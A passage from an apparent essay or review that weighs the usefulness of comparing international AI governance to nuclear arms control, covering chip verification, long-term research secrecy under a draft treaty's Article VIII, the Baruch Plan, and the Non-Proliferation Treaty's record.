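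Hatz concludes that the comparison is still useful because it supplies concepts, warns of past mistakes and makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss. This is a modest claim, since almost any historical comparison could do the same. The review also included only works that set out to draw lessons from the nuclear case, so the writers it covered were likely to consider the comparison useful.

The comparison with nuclear controls works best for chips, which, like enriched uranium, are physical objects that few suppliers can make. One of the reviewed works argues that inspectors could manage AI verification by concentrating on hardware. But chips give off no radiation to detect, and anyone can copy a finished model. The comparison works less well for research. Wartime secrecy about fission had to last only a few years to be useful, but Article VIII would have to hold back knowledge for decades,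 in a field where thousands of people already have the relevant skills.

Political agreement may be just as difficult. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put dangerous nuclear work under an international body. One work Hatz reviewed concludes that the Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance. The draft AI treaty partly avoids this problem by giving China an equal veto, but other countries could object that it preserves the dominance of the United States and China.

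The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has 191 parties and probably limited the number of nuclear states. Still, India, Pakistan and Israel built nuclear weapons without signing it, and North Korea built them after withdrawing. Scher and colleagues argue that the world can't allow even one unsafe superintelligence, so an AI treaty with the same record would fail by their standard.
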